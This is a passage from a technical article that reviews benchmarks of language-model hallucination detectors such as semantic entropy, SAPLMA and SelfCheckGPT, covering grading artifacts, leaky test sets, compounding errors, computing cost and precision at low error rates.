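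On Llama 3.2 3B, the eight detectors that use hidden states averaged 0.66, the same as those that use token probabilities and those that use only text. Scores for the hidden-state detectors ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, so access to hidden states did not guarantee a good detector.

Some of the weaker scores are probably too high. Li and colleagues decide which end of each detector's scale means "risky" after seeing the test results, so they would report an AUROC of 0.42 as 0.58. A developer without labeled answers cannot do that for new questions. The effect is largest on small test sets. One programming dataset had only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and a detector that guessed at random would average nearly 0.6 under this rule. In a smaller comparison by Cherif, semantic entropy did rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones on models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

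The benchmark also changes how some detectors are trained. MIND originally learned without right-or-wrong labels, but here it was trained with them. The semantic entropy probe was trained to predict wrong answers instead of semantic entropy. Their scores therefore show how well label-trained probes work, but are weak evidence of how well the original methods work.

### Why semantic entropy scored lower than in 2024

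In the 2024 experiments, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Part of the drop in OpenHalDet comes from its tasks. Two of its question-answering datasets are multiple choice, and answers like "A" and "B" give an entailment model little meaning to compare. In math, the models wrote out their reasoning, so the program had to compare whole solutions instead of single short sentences like those the 2024 models gave. On TriviaQA, which both studies used, semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.72 for three of OpenHalDet's models and 0.79 for the fourth.

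OpenHalDet also used five extra answers instead of ten. It grouped them with the entailment model RoBERTa because the usual model, DeBERTa, did not work with its software. The 2024 team used GPT-3.5 to group single-sentence answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy with ten answers on Llama 3.1 8B, one of OpenHalDet's models. Like OpenHalDet, it used GPT-4o mini as the grader. It reports an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, while OpenHalDet reports 0.71. The prompts differed, and *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations. Since the model and the source of the questions were the same, much of the gap between 2024 and 2026 seems to come from how researchers set up the method.

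In OpenHalDet, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT used the same five answers and the same RoBERTa model as semantic entropy, and it scored 0.92 on these trivia questions. So neither the number of answers nor the entailment model fully explains semantic entropy's result. One difference is that SelfCheckGPT compares the extra answers with the answer under test, while semantic entropy only measures how much the extra answers vary.

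Another possible cause is how OpenHalDet weights the answers. Li and colleagues describe weighting each one by its probability, but they don't mention the length correction used in 2024. Without it, a short answer can outweigh all the others. Suppose two answers with different meanings have log-probabilities of −5 and −10. The first gets more than 99% of the weight, so the semantic entropy is 0.04, compared with 0.69 if the two answers counted equally.

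The models' errors may also have changed. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy is nearly useless on consistent errors, so its overall AUROC depends on how common those errors are. In the earlier example, raising the share of consistent errors from a fifth to a half would lower the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.66. OpenHalDet does not report that share.

SAPLMA trained on labeled answers from the same dataset as the test set, an advantage that semantic entropy did not have. The size of the TriviaQA test set implies that SAPLMA had about 5,900 training answers for Llama 3.2 3B. The supervised classifier that semantic entropy beat in 2024 had only 400 training questions per dataset.

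In a small OpenHalDet run with at most 60 training answers per dataset, SAPLMA averaged 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the same four datasets in the full test. The small run is noisy because it had only about 20 test answers per dataset, but a probe clearly needs many labels. Those labels also need to come from questions like the ones the probe will be used on, since some probes fell to chance in the transfer tests described earlier.

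A developer with thousands of labeled answers to the kind of question that users ask should therefore try a probe first. For a developer without such labels, OpenHalDet's results favor perplexity, self-evaluation or SelfCheckGPT over its version of semantic entropy, though Janiak and colleagues' results suggest that a more careful version would do better. Results were similar for the benchmark's largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, on which semantic entropy averaged 0.62 and SAPLMA 0.76 across seven datasets. The benchmark included no frontier model from 2026.

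### What the detectors cost

The small run also measured computing time on Llama 3.2 3B, including the time to generate any extra text:

| Detector | Extra text per question | Seconds per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | None | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | One number | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation | One reply | 174 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Five answers | 441 |
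| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 444 |

Semantic entropy took almost 100 times as long as perplexity. Generating the five answers took more than 4 seconds per question, while comparing them took only 0.07 seconds. The times would differ on other hardware, and SAPLMA's figure doesn't include the time needed to label its training answers.

The extra time didn't reliably improve detection. Villani and colleagues found something similar with other models. Their Calibrated Entropy Score, which needs only one answer, was statistically indistinguishable from methods that need several.

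### How grading can distort the scores

Every AUROC depends on labels that mark which answers are wrong. Many studies have produced these labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap developed to evaluate summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference answer share in the same order, then combines the shared fraction of each text into a score from 0 to 1. Researchers often count any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

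This penalizes long answers. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra", only one of the answer's nine words matches. The score is 0.2, so ROUGE-L labels a correct answer as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any correct answer of six or more words is mislabeled this way. A detector that responds only to length would then appear to detect hallucinations.

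Janiak and colleagues had three people judge 200 answers, a sample that deliberately included many on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed. The judges confirmed 40% of the hallucinations that ROUGE-L flagged and 74% of those that GPT-4o mini flagged. Each grader caught 96% of the real errors. The sample exaggerates how often ROUGE-L fails on ordinary answers, but it shows that GPT-4o mini is more trustworthy when the two disagree.

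The change of grader had very different effects on different detectors. These are average AUROCs over three sets of questions:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states of repeated answers vary, beat semantic entropy on both models under ROUGE-L but lost to it on both under the better grader. The largest fall in the study was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to real Google searches, which dropped 31%, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this drop as 45.9% because they divide by the lower number instead of the starting value.

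Showing the models five example answers reduced many of these gaps, probably because their answers then looked more like the short reference answers. Janiak and colleagues also report that simple measures of answer length often matched or beat more complex detectors, including semantic entropy. Length is therefore a useful baseline for any new detector.

Grading mistakes can also make a detector look worse than it is. If they are unrelated to the detector's scores, they pull its AUROC toward 0.5. For example, if a tenth of the answers labeled right and a tenth of those labeled wrong are mislabeled, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74. OpenHalDet's labels from GPT-4o mini probably have some of this effect.

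### Test sets that give the answer away

The wording of test answers can also reveal which ones are false. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six test sets and found that four supply ready-made correct and false answers, whose wording differs in ways a simple program can detect. On one of these, HaluEval, a comparison of word use had an AUROC of 0.98 without access to any model. A probe that scores well on HaluEval may therefore have learned only how the false answers were worded.

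On HaluBench, where word use gave no such clue, SAPLMA and a similar probe by Hussain and Kantarcioglu both scored about 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B. Detectors trained without right-or-wrong labels, including a version of MIND that used labels derived from entropy, scored close to chance. In OpenHalDet, where MIND was trained on right-or-wrong labels, it was among the best detectors. These results suggest that the labels matter more than the probe's design.

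*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (2025)* gives some theoretical support for this. It proves that a detector trained on both correct examples and labeled errors can be reliable. With correct examples alone, the problem is equivalent to identifying a language from samples of it, which is impossible for many classes of languages. The theorem concerns whether a detector can eventually tell if a model hallucinates at all, so it doesn't predict how many labels a practical probe needs.

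The two benchmarks produced different results on RAGTruth, which tests faithfulness to documents. SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 in OpenHalDet, but all 22 detectors that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57. In OpenHalDet, models wrote new answers and GPT-4o mini labeled them, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 existing answers with human labels.

Probes may also have scored well in OpenHalDet partly by recognizing the type of task. Dubanowska and colleagues found that flagging every description of structured data gives an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and question answering, which may have removed that shortcut. Until someone tests both versions of the dataset with the same labels, OpenHalDet's result is weak evidence that probes can detect unfaithful answers.

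### False claims that build on earlier ones

Tan and colleagues studied errors that a model repeats when asked again. A related kind of error can occur within a single long answer. Once a model has invented a university for someone, it may invent a matching degree and graduation year. These later claims can look certain because they follow naturally from the first.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a paper from July 2026, tries to measure this by comparing a model's token probabilities with those of a larger model. For each possible next token, the disagreement is:

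δ = ln P(token | model) − ln P(token | larger model)

Averaged over the tokens the model might pick, the squared disagreement has two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". A model cannot calculate it from its own probabilities alone, because it depends on the larger model's probabilities. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, token entropy and the spread (the square root of the variance) both rose at the first false claim in an answer. The extra entropy halved in less than one token, while the extra spread took 3 to 5 tokens to halve. A detector that relies on token entropy would therefore have only a brief signal.

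Chakrabarti then tested semantic entropy on claims that an AI checker had failed to support with web searches. For each claim, an entailment model classified each of 25 other answers to the same prompt as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score was the entropy over these three outcomes.

| Model | First false claim | False claims directly after another | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
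| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

The later false claims had lower scores on every model and outnumbered the early ones by nearly four to one (10,900 to 2,858). But the test covers only false claims. If true claims late in an answer also score lower, semantic entropy might separate true from false there as well as it does at the start. The results include no AUROC that would show whether it does.

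A low score in this test also has two possible meanings. A false claim's entropy is 0 if all 25 other answers repeat it, but also if none of them mentions the subject, because all 25 judgments are then "neither". The second case would often apply to obscure invented details. The 2024 method for paragraphs avoids this problem by asking direct questions about each claim. However, the model sees the earlier text when it answers those questions, so its answers may stay consistent with an invention in that text.

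In the paper's data, the share of supported claims in answers to a wide range of questions rose from 37% for Qwen3 0.6B to 75% for Qwen3 32B. This contradicts the plain meaning of the paper's broadest claim, that "bigger language models are less reliable". The relative increase in errors from the start of an answer to the end did grow with model size.

In biographies, the error rate rose over the course of an answer by 5.8% of its starting value for the 1.7B model and by 229.6% for the 32B model. The paper's headline figure of 39-fold growth is the ratio of these two increases. But the smaller model started with an error rate of about 90%, so its rate could not have risen by more than 11%. The larger model's estimated rate rose from about 14% to roughly 45%, still well below the smaller model's final rate of roughly 95%.

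Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no such ceiling. On that scale, the rise within an answer only doubled between these two models, from 0.82 to 1.65. Among Llama models writing the same kind of biography, the rise shrank from 1.89 at 1 billion parameters to 1.23 at 8 billion. A fairer conclusion is that larger models make fewer false claims throughout an answer, but their early claims have improved more than their late ones.

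There is better evidence that one error leads to another. In answers that mixed true and false claims, Qwen3 8B made a false claim 50% of the time after a false one and 29% of the time after a true one. But errors would also cluster because some parts of a subject are harder than others.

Chakrabarti made models less likely, as they wrote, to pick tokens on which their disagreement with a larger model was unusually high or low. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is evidence that picking such tokens contributes to false claims. However, the method needs the larger model at every step, and the figures are for the best of several settings, which Chakrabarti chose after seeing the results.

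### Why most alarms can be false

As the example of models A and B showed, a larger share of a detector's alarms is false when errors are rarer. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 240 of those and 140 of the 700 right answers, so 63% of its 380 alarms are correct.

If only 4% of answers are wrong, the same detector flags 32 of the 40 wrong answers and 192 of the 960 right ones. Now only 14% of its alarms are correct. In general:

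precision = recall × error rate ÷ (recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate))

A 4% error rate is realistic for a current model. Gemini 4 Carbon's error rate was at most about 4% on AA-Omniscience, a test designed to be difficult.

The detector in this example is also better than most in OpenHalDet. Its AUROC is 0.88 if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The next table compares it with detectors whose AUROCs are 0.78 and 0.62, the averages for SAPLMA and semantic entropy on question answering. Each detector uses the threshold at which the share of wrong answers it misses equals the share of right answers it flags.

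| AUROC | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Correct alarms, 30% wrong | Correct alarms, 4% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 80% | 20% | 63% | 14% |
| 0.78 | 71% | 29% | 51% | 9% |
| 0.62 | 59% | 41% | 38% | 6% |

When 4% of answers are wrong, an answer flagged by a detector with an AUROC of 0.62 is only slightly more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. A higher threshold would make flags more reliable but would miss more errors. To catch 80% of errors with at least half of its flags correct, a detector could flag no more than 3.3% of right answers.

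Error rates also vary by subject. Cherif found a 37-fold difference among the three subject areas in one benchmark. If the rates were 2% and 74%, for example, a detector that catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones would have a precision of 8% in the first area and 92% in the second, meaning that those shares of its alarms would be correct. Developers should therefore measure precision separately for each kind of question.

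Whether many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the program does with flagged answers. If it withholds them, the error rate among the remaining answers falls from 4% to about 1%, but users lose a fifth of the right answers. If it instead runs a web search for each flagged answer, it searches on 22% of questions and can try to correct 80% of the errors.
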